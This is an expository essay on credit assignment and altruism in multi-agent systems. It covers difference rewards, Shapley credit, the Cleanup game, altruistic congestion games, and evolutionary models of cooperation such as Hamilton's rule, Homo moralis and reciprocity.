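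The two requirements can also conflict. Suppose a group's payoff is x times y, where one agent chooses x, another chooses y, and both numbers can be negative. Raising x helps the group if y is positive and hurts it if y is negative. A reward that depended only on x would be perfectly learnable, but it couldn't match the group's interest in both cases.

A shared reward is always aligned, because it is the group's payoff. Wolpert and Tumer note that when rewards are aligned, every Nash equilibrium is a local maximum of the group's payoff, meaning that no agent can raise that payoff by changing its action alone. This doesn't guarantee the best result, since Low-Low is a local maximum in Hi-Lo. Better rewards can help agents learn the effects of their own actions, but the agents may still need a way to change their actions together.

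### Subtracting what the others would have achieved

To keep the alignment of the shared reward while removing most of its noise, Wolpert and Tumer give each agent a difference reward. If G is the group's payoff, agent i receives:

D_i = G(all) − G(all without i)

If agent i changes its action and the others don't, the second term stays the same because it leaves agent i out. D_i therefore rises or falls by exactly as much as G, so the reward is aligned. The subtraction also removes what the others would have produced without agent i, which makes the reward more learnable. In the public goods game with 100 players, if we treat an absent player as one who keeps its unit, the difference reward is 1 for contributing and 0 for keeping. The agent's own choice explains all of the variance in its reward instead of 1%.

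Wolpert and Tumer call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The calculation replaces agent i's action with a fixed default, such as doing nothing, and recomputes G with everyone else's actions unchanged, so it doesn't require predicting how the others would have reacted to agent i's absence.

They tested the idea on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only when it isn't too crowded. Every week, 168 agents each picked one of seven nights to attend. A night with x visitors was worth x × e^(−x/6) to the group. This value is highest at six visitors and falls towards zero as the crowd grows. Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for each night, adjusted it after every visit, and picked nights with higher estimates more often. In one version all seven nights counted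 equally, and in another only one night counted.

Wolpert and Tumer compared three rewards, averaging the results over 50 runs. The selfish reward gave each agent an equal share of the value of the night it attended.

| Reward | Only one night counts | All seven nights count |
|---|---|---|
| Group total | Best result after 1,250 weeks | Best result after 6,500 weeks |
| Difference reward | Best result about 5 times sooner | Best result over 30 times sooner |
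| Selfish reward | Poor, and worse as agents learned | Poor, and worse as agents learned |

The selfish agents did badly because an agent could raise its own reward by making a move that lowered the group's total. When all seven nights count, the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2. An agent on the crowded night gets almost nothing. If it moves to a night with six visitors, its equal share rises to about 0.31, but the group's total falls by about 0.03. Selfish agents therefore tend to keep moving until there are 24 on every night, which gives a total of only about 3.1. Under the difference reward, the same move earns the agent about −0.03, so it has a reason to stay.

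The agents rewarded with the total also had the right incentive, but they learned slowly. As the number of agents grew, they had more difficulty extracting the information they needed from the total, while this problem was much smaller with the difference reward. In the bar experiment, the agents rewarded with the total still improved and reached the best result, although it took up to 125 simulated years. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that a team reward gives individual agents no direction in which to improve.

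Wolpert and Tumer also describe a simulation in which network routers learned from approximate difference rewards. These routers had imperfect knowledge of the network, yet they carried more traffic overall than routers that each knew the quickest path for their own data and used it.

### When the comparison goes wrong

*The End of Reward Engineering* also argues that difference rewards scale poorly and require privileged information. That wasn't a problem in the bar, where an agent only needed to know the attendance on its own night. In other systems, someone has to know what each agent affects, and a mistake can make the reward harmful.

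Wolpert and Tumer built an experiment to show this. Some agents were leaders, each with two followers who always attended on the same night as their leader. Suppose a leader and its followers produce 1 for the group on Tuesday and 0 on Monday. The payoff formula also gives a value, say 2, for the impossible case where the leader goes on Monday and the followers go on Tuesday. If the difference reward is calculated by moving only the leader to Monday, the leader gets 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing Tuesday and 0 for choosing Monday, so it learns to choose Monday, the worse night.

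With payoffs designed to make this mistake as damaging as possible, the group's results got worse as the agents learned. Wolpert and Tumer then had the system use attendance records to estimate which agents' choices went together, and include those agents in the comparison. After this correction at week 500, the results quickly rose to the best possible level.

A similar difficulty arose in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026). Several agents each described a region of a medical image, and another agent combined their descriptions into a report. The researchers gave each regional agent a difference reward by deleting its description and measuring how much the report's score fell. This worked slightly worse than a simpler shared reward, which gave every agent the score of the whole report. The researchers explain that a missing description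 is an unfamiliar input for the combining agent, so the fall in the score partly reflects how well that agent handles the gap.

### Credit that adds up

Difference rewards also don't generally add up to the group's payoff. If it takes two people to lift a heavy box, each person's difference reward is the full value of lifting it. If either could lift it alone, each person's difference reward is zero. This matters when the group has a fixed amount to divide, but not when the reward is only used for training.

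With the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced, the members' credits always add up to the group's payoff. Each member's credit is the amount its arrival adds to that payoff when members join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. In both box examples, each person gets half of the payoff.

However, Shapley credit can fail the alignment requirement. Suppose agent B picks apples and would collect 4 on its own. Agent A can either pick apples too or clean a polluted river so that more apples grow.

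| A's action | Apples if A is alone | Apples if B is alone | Apples together | A's Shapley credit | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Clean | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

If A picks, it adds 4 when it arrives first and 1 when it arrives second, which averages 2.5. If it cleans, it adds 0 when first and 2 when second, which averages 1. Shapley credit therefore encourages A to pick, although the pair would collect more if A cleaned. The difference reward encourages cleaning. The two methods disagree because half the weight in A's Shapley credit goes to an imaginary case where B is absent and cleaning is useless.

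Computing the exact Shapley value also requires the payoff of every possible subgroup. Six agents can form 64 subgroups (counting the empty one) and 20 can form more than a million, so practical methods need approximations or small groups. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trained teams of language models with Shapley-based credit. Over 180 training steps, accuracy rose steadily from 27.53 to 33.70, while the results of two other methods fluctuated. Shapley credit can evidently be a useful training signal even without a general guarantee that what benefits the agent benefits the group.

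### Too many cleaners

Credit assignment is especially hard when group members need to do different jobs and some jobs bring no direct reward. A standard test is Cleanup, a computer game in which agents move around a map with a river and an orchard. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste builds up in the river and stops apples from growing unless agents remove it, but cleaning earns nothing. Each agent earns more by eating while others clean, but if none of them clean, the apples soon run out.

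Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, divided six agents into three teams of two. Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of its own payoff, its team's average payoff and the average payoff of all six agents (the "system"). The weights added up to 1 and varied in steps of 0.2, which gave 21 combinations. The researchers ran each combination with eight random seeds.

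| Weight on self | Weight on team | Weight on system | Mean reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Pure self-interest did worst of the 21 weightings. But full concern for the system was far from best, since moving 0.2 of the weight from the system to the agent itself raised the mean reward by 33%. With those weights, an agent gets 0.33 for each apple it eats and 0.13 for each apple another agent eats, so it counts other agents' payoffs at 40% of its own, an altruism weight of 0.4.

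In a representative run with full weight on the system, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples. With weights of 0.2 on self and 0.8 on the system, two cleaned and four picked. The same split appeared with 0.2 on self and 0.8 on team, where two of the three teams each supplied one cleaner. With 0.4 on self and 0.6 on team, only one team divided the work properly, and the group had fewer than two full-time cleaners.

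These roles come from a single run for each setting, so they illustrate the averages but don't fully explain them. The numbers are also not quite consistent. Radke and colleagues report about 600 apples for each of the four pickers in the best setting, which would give a mean of 400 per agent, well above 305.5.

They suggest that sharing rewards among more agents makes credit assignment harder. When all rewards are shared, a cleaner receives a steady reward from the two pickers, so the effect of its own first attempts at picking is hard to detect. Putting a small weight on its own payoff makes the effect of each apple it picks easier to detect.

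This hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a coordination problem. If one cleaner could have raised the total by switching to picking, the agents missed an improvement that a clearer signal should help them find. If the total would have risen only if two cleaners switched together, the group was stuck in something like Low-Low, and even a perfect difference reward would give neither cleaner a reason to switch alone.

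Agents that cared only about the whole system did better in a simpler test by the same researchers. They split 25 agents into five teams of five, paired agents at random, and had each pair play the donation game with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. The agents that cared only about the system all learned to cooperate, which gives the highest possible total payoff, while those that cared only about themselves immediately learned to defect. Agents chose directly between "cooperate" and "defect", so they didn't have to discover a division of labour.

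Nearly all the agents that cared only about their team learned to cooperate with outsiders as well as teammates, even though their rewards didn't favour it. For these agents, cooperating is worthwhile on average only if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c), which is 1/3 here. The actual chance was 1/5, and the agents could see which team their partner belonged to. The group benefited from their failure to learn what their rewards favoured. Radke and colleagues suspect that the good results of cooperating with teammates strengthened the agents' habit of cooperating. Researchers therefore can't infer what a reward encourages just from how agents behave after training.

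### Later evidence and possible remedies

*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), an earlier study from the same group, also found that six Cleanup agents did better in teams of two or three than when all six shared rewards or none did. Because the researchers and the game were the same, this doesn't independently confirm the result. Radke and colleagues acknowledge that previous work had found the highest Cleanup rewards when agents learned from everyone's payoffs, so the advantage of partial selfishness may depend on the learning method or the details of the game. The drone study independently supports the wider claim that shared rewards slow learning as groups grow, while the radiology study shows that they don't always cause problems.

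More recent methods still aim to raise the group's payoff, but give each agent a clearer signal. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) starts from the fact that adding payoffs together loses information, because the separate payoffs cannot be recovered from the total. The researchers therefore use the separate payoffs, together with an estimate of which agents affect each other, to improve the team's result. If an agent can affect only two neighbours, for example, it needs to learn only from its own payoff and theirs, and the other payoffs are noise. The method has to infer each agent's neighbours from what that agent can observe, which the researchers say is difficult in practice.

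Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address the division of labour. They consider two self-driving cars at a crossing without signals. The cars may crash if both put speed first, or both wait if they put safety first. The pair does better if one is more cautious than the other. In their method, all agents share a team reward, and each has extra rewards for objectives such as efficiency or safety. A separate learned component adjusts the weight each agent gives to these objectives to try to improve the team's result.

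Wang and colleagues prove that differences between the agents' priorities can speed up the team's improvement. The proof assumes that each agent's priorities differ from the average in a direction that suits what it can contribute to the team. Making the slower of two cars the more aggressive one, for instance, might not help. The theorem therefore supports well-chosen differences, which still have to be learned. Wang and colleagues also report better performance in several simulated tasks and a traffic-control scenario.

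A single program that controlled every agent would not need to assign credit to each one, only to find the best combination of actions. But in a version of Cleanup with nine possible actions, six agents have 531,441 combinations at every step, and ten agents have almost 3.5 billion. Wang and colleagues use a common compromise, which is to pool the agents' observations during training and let each agent act on its own observations afterwards.

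### Who does the unpaid work

Even when agents learn an efficient division of labour, the burden may fall unevenly. In the bar problem, the arrangement with the highest total reward lets 36 agents enjoy nights that aren't too crowded, while the other 132 get almost nothing. That arrangement would fail almost any standard that gives weight to fairness or to the worst-off member.

Radke and colleagues cite a warning by McKee and colleagues that average rewards can hide inequality severe enough to threaten a group's stability. Their own measure of equality has a similar limitation, because they apply it to rewards after sharing. Full system weight gives every agent the same reward, so the outcome counts as perfectly equal even if two agents eat all the apples. Measured by apples eaten, their fully collectivist run was much less equal than the run with four pickers. This inequality may not matter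 if the reward is only a training signal, but it does if the agents need the apples themselves.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, measured what each agent obtained when five agents played a version of Cleanup. They tested each learning method on eight random seeds that they hadn't used to tune it. In the most productive method, each agent's reward was its own payoff plus a weight times the average of the others' recent payoffs. This rewards an agent for helping others, regardless of how the gains are distributed, though it isn't exactly the group's total.

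The group collected 1,530 apples in an episode, yet its poorest agent got none. The richest ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A fairer method penalised agents for being ahead of or behind the others. Each of the five agents then did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, but the group collected about 12% fewer apples.

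| | Most productive method | Fairer method |
|---|---|---|
| Average apples per agent | About 306 | About 270 |
| Nash welfare | 70 | 270 |

Nash welfare is essentially a geometric mean, which equals the ordinary average when everyone gets the same amount and falls sharply when someone gets almost nothing. Researchers who judge methods by total output would choose the first method, and those who use Nash welfare would choose the second.

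The fairer method was more fragile, and cooperation under it collapsed when agents could see only part of the map. Its success also depended on how agents judged who was ahead. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks better off than one that has just cleaned, although the cleaner may be about to eat. When agents compared only the payoffs so far and had a strong aversion to being ahead, they stopped eating. The successful version also estimated what each agent was likely to gain in future.

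Taking turns at the unpleasant job would be fair without making anyone do two jobs at once, but agents have trouble learning to do it. Mohamed and colleagues also used a game in which three of five agents must lose 1 each by pulling a lever so that the other two can leave a room and gain 10 each. Several methods reached the best possible total of 17, but the same agents pulled the lever every time. The researchers then had each agent keep a record of everyone's past gains and discount its own gains when it had been ahead. This spread the burden, but the total fell to about a quarter of the best possible, because the agents could not tell whose turn it was.

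### Is the aim at fault, or the signal?

The bar experiment is the best evidence that the problem is the signal. The total and the difference reward give an agent the same incentives, because they differ only by an amount the agent can't influence. But agents with the total took about 5 times longer to learn in one version and over 30 times longer in the other. Agents that already understood how their actions affected the group wouldn't have this problem. For example, someone who knows that pollution stops apples growing can decide to clean the river without first learning from hundreds of rewards.

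The Cleanup results are weaker evidence, since they might reflect a coordination problem instead. They also don't show that selfish aims are better for the group. Radke and colleagues judged every setting by the average payoff of all six agents, a collectivist standard, and found that a little selfishness in the training signal helped to meet it. A designer can therefore choose the group's goal separately from the reward each member learns from.

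Apart from noise, collectivist learning has the practical disadvantage of needing more information. An individualist has to observe only its own payoff. A shared reward requires someone to observe everyone's payoffs, and a difference reward also requires an estimate of what would have happened without each agent.

Mohamed and colleagues found a partial solution. Each of their agents learned to predict its own payoff from what it saw and did, then used the same predictions to judge how well the others were doing. In Cleanup, this generally worked about as well as giving agents access to everyone's actual payoffs. The method is most accurate when all agents value the same things. When the researchers made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents, a group that maximised its total payoff would have let those two eat more. Instead, they ate about as many as the others, even when agents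 had access to everyone's actual payoffs.

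## When only some agents serve the group

A designer can give every agent in a simulation the same reward, but most real groups are mixed. For example, a carmaker might program its self-driving cars to reduce everyone's travel time, while the commuters around them care only about their own. When altruists hold back, selfish agents may take the space they leave, and the group can end up worse off even though nobody meant to exploit anyone. If selfish agents get higher payoffs than altruists, they may spread through reproduction or imitation until few altruists remain.

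### Giving way on the road

On a simple road network, concern for others shortens the average journey. Suppose two roads join the same two towns, and there are so many drivers that each has only a tiny effect on traffic. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The second road never takes longer than an hour, so selfish drivers all choose it, and every journey takes an hour. If half the drivers used each road, the average would fall to 45 minutes, the lowest possible.

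The price of anarchy measures this kind of loss. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 1/0.75, or 4/3. For a class of games, it is the highest ratio of any game in the class, which is also 4/3 for selfish traffic on networks where delays rise linearly with traffic.

An altruistic driver counts its own delay plus the delay it causes others. On the second road each of these is x, for a total of 2x, so altruists use it only until it carries half the traffic. This gives the best outcome without any coordination. According to *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020), a fully altruistic population reaches the best outcome on every network of this kind, but a partly altruistic one may not. Brown measures the harm with the perversity index, which is the total delay with some altruists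 divided by the total delay if all the drivers were selfish, again for the worst case in a class of networks.

Suppose half the traffic, group A, can use road 1 or road 2, while the other half, group B, can use road 1 or road 3. Road 1 takes 2x hours, road 2 takes 1.9 hours and road 3 takes 1 hour.

| | Average hours, A | Average hours, B | Average hours, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone selfish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
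| A altruistic, B selfish | 1.9 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Everyone altruistic | 0.9975 | 1 | 0.99875 |

When everyone is selfish, A's drivers all take road 1, which then takes 2 × 0.5 = 1 hour, and B's drivers take road 3. If A's drivers become altruistic, they also count the delay they cause others. Taking road 1 means a 1-hour trip plus 1 hour added to the others' combined delay, for a total of 2 hours, so they prefer road 2 at 1.9 hours. As they leave, road 1 becomes faster than road 3, and B's drivers switch to it until it takes an hour again. Road 1 ends up as crowded as before, A's drivers travel for nearly twice as long, and B's drivers save no time.

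If B is altruistic too, its drivers stay off road 1, so nearly all of A's drivers can use it. The total is then very slightly lower than when everyone is selfish.

In Brown's own version of this network, road 2 takes exactly 2 hours, which leaves the altruists indifferent. In the worst equilibrium they all use road 2 and the average journey takes 1.5 hours. No network in the class Brown studies does worse when delays rise in a straight line. More generally, if delays are polynomials of degree p (p = 1 for a straight line), the perversity index is:

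1 + p × (the smaller of the altruistic and selfish shares)

The index therefore has a maximum of 1 + p/2, when half the traffic is altruistic and half is selfish. At p = 1 this maximum is 1.5, while the price of anarchy for purely selfish traffic is 4/3. At p = 4 the two values are 3 and about 2.15. In this sense, partial altruism can be worse than complete selfishness.

The smaller share matters because only the altruists are harmed. Brown uses an earlier result that, on these networks, the selfish drivers' total delay never rises when other drivers become altruistic. If there are few altruists, few drivers are harmed, and if there are few selfish drivers, little traffic fills the space that altruists leave.

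The bound applies to networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. The example also depends on A having no access to road 3. If everyone could use all three roads, A's altruists would take road 3 instead of road 2, and the average would stay at 1 hour. The average would start to fall once altruists made up more than half the traffic, and would reach 0.875 hours with everyone altruistic. Brown cites earlier work showing that altruism never raises the total delay on parallel roads open to everyone, but that it can on more complex networks, even when everyone has access to every route. These are all worst-case results, so they don't show how likely altruism is to increase delays in a particular city.

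The altruists in the example have the right aim but predict poorly how other drivers will react. An A driver on road 2 who considers returning to road 1 calculates that this would raise total delay by 0.1, because it treats B's choices as fixed. But a B driver would respond by switching to road 3, so road 1 would be no more crowded than before, and the returning driver would save 0.9 hours without delaying anyone else. If A's drivers planned together and took B's reaction into account, they would all stay on road 1. Engineers call this approach Stackelberg routing. Brown reports that it works well on simple networks and badly on complex ones.

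The same problem affects congestion charges. A toll equal to the cost of the delay a driver causes others makes a selfish driver behave like an altruist. If half the drivers don't respond to the toll, perhaps because they are rich or their employer pays, traffic can end up worse than with no toll.

### When each driver makes a difference

A single altruist can prevent a small group of drivers from reaching a stable choice of roads. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2018) gives an example with three egoists, one altruist and two identical roads. Each road takes 4 minutes with one driver, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four.

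If two drivers use each road, the total travel time is 4 × 8 = 32. The altruist can reduce this to 3 × 9 + 4 = 31 by moving to the other road, since a third driver there adds little delay. But an egoist on the crowded road can then cut its time from 9 to 8 by switching, which restores the even split. The altruist moves again, and the cycle never ends because no arrangement is an equilibrium.

The outcome can be good even without an equilibrium. Here the total alternates between 32 and 31, and four egoists would settle at 32, so the altruist does no harm. In practice, though, nobody can predict where the drivers will be. Hoefer and Skopalik show that an equilibrium always exists when all delays rise in a straight line, because any series of moves must then end if each move is an improvement by the standards of the driver making it. With other kinds of delay, deciding whether an equilibrium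 exists can be computationally intractable.

Where equilibria do exist, altruism can make the worst of them worse. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies agents whose altruism weight runs from 0 to 1, including in cost-sharing games, where everyone who uses a facility pays an equal part of its cost.

Suppose ten households can each use either of two water pumps, and each pump's users split its cost equally. One pump costs 1 a day to run and the other costs K, and all ten households currently use the expensive one. A household that switches alone pays 1 instead of K/10, but leaves its old share to the other nine. With altruism weight w, it switches only if (1 − w) × K/10 is more than 1. Individualists (w = 0) stay with the expensive pump only if K is at most 10, and households with w = 1/2 stay only if K is at most 20. Full collectivists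 (w = 1) stay however large K is, because a household that leaves alone adds 1 to the group's bill and saves the group nothing. These limits match the price of anarchy of n/(1 − w) that Chen and colleagues prove as a general bound for n players.

The collectivist households are stuck like players at Low-Low in Hi-Lo. Chen and colleagues explain that altruists tend to find more situations stable because they also count how a move affects everyone else. Some of the extra equilibria may be very good and others very bad, so Chen and colleagues also look at the best equilibrium. Their upper bounds on its inefficiency fall as altruism rises.

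They report the following ratios to the lowest possible cost for games in which delays rise in a straight line and everyone has the same altruism weight:

| Altruism weight | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium, at most | Worst equilibrium when each agent picks one resource from the same list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 2.8 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Altruism helps even in a mixed population in the simple case where everyone has the same options, shown in the last column. If half the agents are pure altruists and half are purely selfish, the bound is 1.2, which is between the values for all-altruist and all-selfish groups. In another class of games, where players place facilities and extra facilities add less and less benefit, the worst-case ratio is 2 whatever the mixture of motives.

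Caring more about others than about oneself raises the risk further. In *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, Bilò (2013) reports that with straight-line delays the worst case grows without limit as agents put less weight on themselves. When agents put a weight of 3 on each other player, the worst case is 5 times the lowest possible cost. Bilò also considers agents who care about only some of the others, such as friends or relatives. If nobody cares more about another player than about themselves, the worst equilibrium can cost 17/3 (about 5.7) times the optimum, compared with 2.5 times under pure selfishness and 3 times under equal concern for everyone.

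An equilibrium may also fail to exist when concern is one-sided. Bilò proves that one always exists if each pair of players care about each other equally and no player cares more about another player than about themselves. Bilò also gives three-player examples with no equilibrium when either condition fails.

### Why free riders spread

On the roads, the selfish drivers never did worse than the altruists and usually did better. If agents reproduce or copy each other according to their payoffs, that difference changes the mix of selfish and altruistic agents in the group.

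In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose a share x of a large population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and pairs form at random. Everyone has the same chance, x, of meeting a cooperator, so cooperators earn bx − c on average and defectors earn bx. Defectors therefore earn c more at every value of x. When half the population cooperates, cooperators average 0.5 and defectors average 1.5.

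Suppose each agent's number of offspring is proportional to 10 plus its payoff, and offspring behave like their parents. If cooperators start as half the population, they fall below 1% of it after about 46 generations. The average payoff drops from 1 to less than 0.02, although a population made up only of cooperators would have averaged 2. The result is similar when agents copy whoever is doing better, including when language models write the strategies being copied.

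Yamada and Sakama (2013), in *Evolution of Self-Interested Agents*, observed a similar shift in a less abstract setting. Their simulated agents began by telling each other where to find food. In environments with limited resources, a genetic algorithm, which copies and varies the more successful agents, produced selfish agents over generations that used food without sharing what they knew.

### When cooperators meet each other

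The calculation changes if cooperators are more likely than defectors to meet cooperators. Call the difference between the two chances r, the degree of assortment. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector does so with probability (1 − r)x. Their average payoffs are:

Cooperator: b × (r + (1 − r)x) − c

Defector: b × (1 − r)x

Cooperators earn rb − c more than defectors, so they do at least as well when r is at least c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. At r = 0.4 and x = 0.5, for example, cooperators meet other cooperators 70% of the time and earn 1.1, while defectors meet them 30% of the time and earn 0.9.

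This condition is a form of Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who used it to explain why animals help their relatives. A gene for helping tends to benefit copies of itself when the recipient is a relative. In his version, r is relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If b = 3 and c = 1, a tendency to help full siblings can spread, but a tendency to help half-siblings can't.

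The ratio c/b is also the altruism weight at which an agent starts to cooperate in this game. An agent above that weight cooperates whoever its partner is, but agents like it will die out unless assortment is high enough.

Competition between groups, like kinship, can create assortment. Suppose a population has m groups of at most n members. A group that reaches its maximum size sometimes splits in two, and another group then disappears. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators in the same group, but groups with more cooperators grow and split faster. If splits are rare and payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, cooperation can spread when b/c is above 1 + n/m. With groups of up to 20, a b/c of 3 is enough only if there are more than 10 groups. Many small groups help because they are more likely to differ from each other.

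People also help strangers. In *Explaining altruistic behavior in humans*, Gintis, Bowles and colleagues argue that kinship and the expectation of a returned favour do not easily explain how unrelated people behave in experiments. They point to strong reciprocity, a disposition to cooperate with others and to punish those who don't, even at a personal loss. Unlike unconditional cooperation, strong reciprocity makes defection less rewarding.

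### Which motives can last

Hamilton's rule compares two fixed behaviours. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull allowed agents to have any goals and asked which goals could resist invasion by others.

Their answer combines self-interest with the Kantian reasoning described earlier. A *Homo moralis* puts a weight of 1 − κ on its own payoff given the other player's actual choice, and a weight of κ (the Greek letter kappa) on the payoff it would get if the other player made the same choice as it did. At κ = 0 it is an ordinary individualist, and at κ = 1 it is fully Kantian. In the donation game, cooperating changes its weighted payoff by κb − c, so it cooperates when κ is at least c/b.

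Alger and Weibull show that evolution favours a κ equal to the degree of assortment. To see why, imagine that almost everyone in a population takes action y and a rare mutant takes action x. With assortment r, the mutant meets another mutant with probability r and an ordinary member the rest of the time. Its average payoff is:

(1 − r) × (payoff from x against y) + r × (payoff from x against x)

This is the quantity that a *Homo moralis* with κ = r maximises. A population of such agents chooses the action that would serve a rare mutant best, so no mutant that acts differently can do better. Mutants can invade a population whose goals lead it to act differently from *Homo moralis*. Pure self-interest resists invasion when r is zero, but generally doesn't when r is positive.

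A moral motive of this kind differs from altruism, although the two often produce the same behaviour. In the fishing example with two fishers, agents with κ = 1/2 each catch about 3.4, as altruists with w = 1/2 do. In Hi-Lo, however, altruists can get stuck at Low-Low, while a *Homo moralis* whose partner chooses Low scores Low at 1 and High at 2κ, so it switches to High if κ is above 1/2.

The theorem assumes a very large population in which agents meet in pairs and both players have the same options and payoffs. It also assumes that the degree of assortment is set from outside the model and that a *Homo moralis* has only one best action. It further assumes that agents correctly anticipate how people generally behave but can't observe each other's goals. If they could, they could respond to those goals, and other motives might then succeed. The theorem is about which motives can survive,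 and those motives may be bad for the group. If r is 1/4 in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/4 is partly moral but still defects, and everyone gets nothing.

### Helping those who look alike

Assortment can arise simply because offspring stay near their parents. The social scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated this on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent carries one of four visible tags, such as a colour, and has one rule for whether to help neighbours with its own tag and another for neighbours with a different tag. In every cycle, an immigrant with a random tag and rules arrives, and each agent plays the donation game with up to four neighbours. An agent's chance of reproducing starts at 12%, falls by 1 percentage point each time it gives help and rises by 3 points each time it receives help. Offspring settle in an empty neighbouring square and nearly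 always inherit their parent's tag and rules. Each agent then has a 10% chance of dying.

The table gives the average shares near the end of 2,000 cycles. The last column comes from later runs that allowed only one strategy at a time.

| Strategy | Helps own tag | Helps other tags | Share of population | Number of agents when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No | 75% | 1,615 |
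| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes | 15% | 1,707 |
| Selfish | No | No | 8% | 659 |
| Traitorous | No | Yes | 2% | 966 |

In runs with only these two strategies, humanitarians outnumbered selfish agents by 1,517 to 143, so selfish agents were not what held the humanitarians back. Selfish agents live mostly beside their own selfish relatives, who give them nothing, while humanitarians live mostly among other humanitarians. This clustering protected unconditional cooperators in a way that random matching does not.

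Humanitarian agents lost to ethnocentric agents by 1,369 to 257. The two strategies behave identically inside a cluster with a single tag. But where clusters with different tags meet, a humanitarian loses 0.01 by helping an ethnocentric neighbour and gets nothing back, while the neighbour gains 0.03. The ethnocentric agent is then more likely to fill the next empty square.

This advantage depends on borders, which are rare while the grid is filling up. Early in 50 repeated runs, humanitarians led in 16, ethnocentric agents led in 16, and neither had a clear lead in 18. After about 300 cycles the grid was full, and just under a fifth of interactions were between agents with different tags. Ethnocentric agents came to dominate in all 50 runs.

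Evolutionary success and group welfare favor different strategies here. If group welfare is measured by how many agents the grid supports, a purely humanitarian population does best, with 1,707. When all four strategies compete, the total is about 1,580. Ethnocentric agents could be called collectivists with a narrower idea of the group, and their success leaves the whole population about 7% smaller than it could be. That loss is small compared with the loss under universal selfishness, which supports only 659 agents.

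Hammond and Axelrod's result held when the main settings were doubled or halved, but it relies on the clustering that results when agents stay where they were born. In models without this clustering, ethnocentrism evolved only with a large number of tags and restrictive assumptions about mutation. Agents inherit their tag along with their strategy, so a shared tag is a fairly reliable sign that a neighbour will help. But a selfish mutant still receives help from every ethnocentric neighbour with the same tag.

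### Helping those who help

A more reliable guide is how a partner has behaved. Sen (1996), in *Reciprocity*, tested this with simulated couriers, typically 100 of them with 100 to 500 packages each. Four routes led out from a central depot. A courier could ask another one heading the same way to take its package, which cost the helper something but saved the courier more. Sen compared four types:

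- Philanthropic couriers accepted every request.
- Selfish couriers asked for help but never gave it.
- Individual couriers neither asked nor helped.
- Reciprocative couriers decided by keeping accounts.

A reciprocative courier's chance of agreeing depends on the extra cost C of the favour and on its balance B with the courier who asks, meaning the help it has received from that courier minus the help it has given:

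P = 1 / (1 + exp((C − h − B) / τ))

Here h is the cost at which a courier with an even balance agrees half the time, and τ (tau) sets how sharply its willingness falls as the cost rises. In Sen's illustration, h is 2 and τ is 0.75, so a courier with an even balance agrees to a favour costing 1 about 79% of the time and a favour costing 4 about 6% of the time. If it has given a partner 4 more than it got back, it agrees to that partner's requests for a favour costing 2 only about once in 200 times. A selfish courier can therefore get a few favours from each reciprocator but not a steady supply.

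Sen preferred this chance-based rule to copying a partner's last move, because favours differ in size. Under strict copying, you would owe a two-hour drive to the airport to someone who had spent five minutes collecting your photographs. The chance-based rule also settles who helps first, since couriers sometimes help partners who have not yet helped them. Sen reports that the reciprocators came close to the best possible performance and shared the work fairly. Philanthropic couriers do even better when everyone is philanthropic, but they have no protection against selfish ones.

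Cesta, Miceli and Rizzo (1996), in *Effects of different interaction attitudes on a multi-agent system performance*, studied exploiters in a similar society by comparing solitary, parasitic, selfish and "social" agents. The social agents, which both gave help and asked for it, could tolerate exploiters without serious danger to the whole system. Agents that could look after themselves did better than agents that depended totally on others. Follow-up experiments varied the amount of resources, how readily agents gave help, and the ratio of exploiters to social agents, and the social agents still did well with a few exceptions. Cesta and Miceli (2001), in *Coexisting agents*, add that the danger posed by each kind of exploiter depends on the environment.

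These results seem to conflict with those of Yamada and Sakama, whose sharing agents gave way to selfish ones. The crucial difference is that Cesta and Miceli fixed each agent's attitude, so exploiters could take advantage of the social agents but couldn't multiply. A society may cope well with a fixed number of free riders yet be unable to keep that number from growing.

### The price of being conditional

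Conditional cooperation resists free riders because most of its benefits go to other cooperators. In a ten-round donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1, two copiers, who start by cooperating and then repeat their partner's last move, earn 20 each. A copier who meets a constant defector loses 1 in total, and the defector gains 3.

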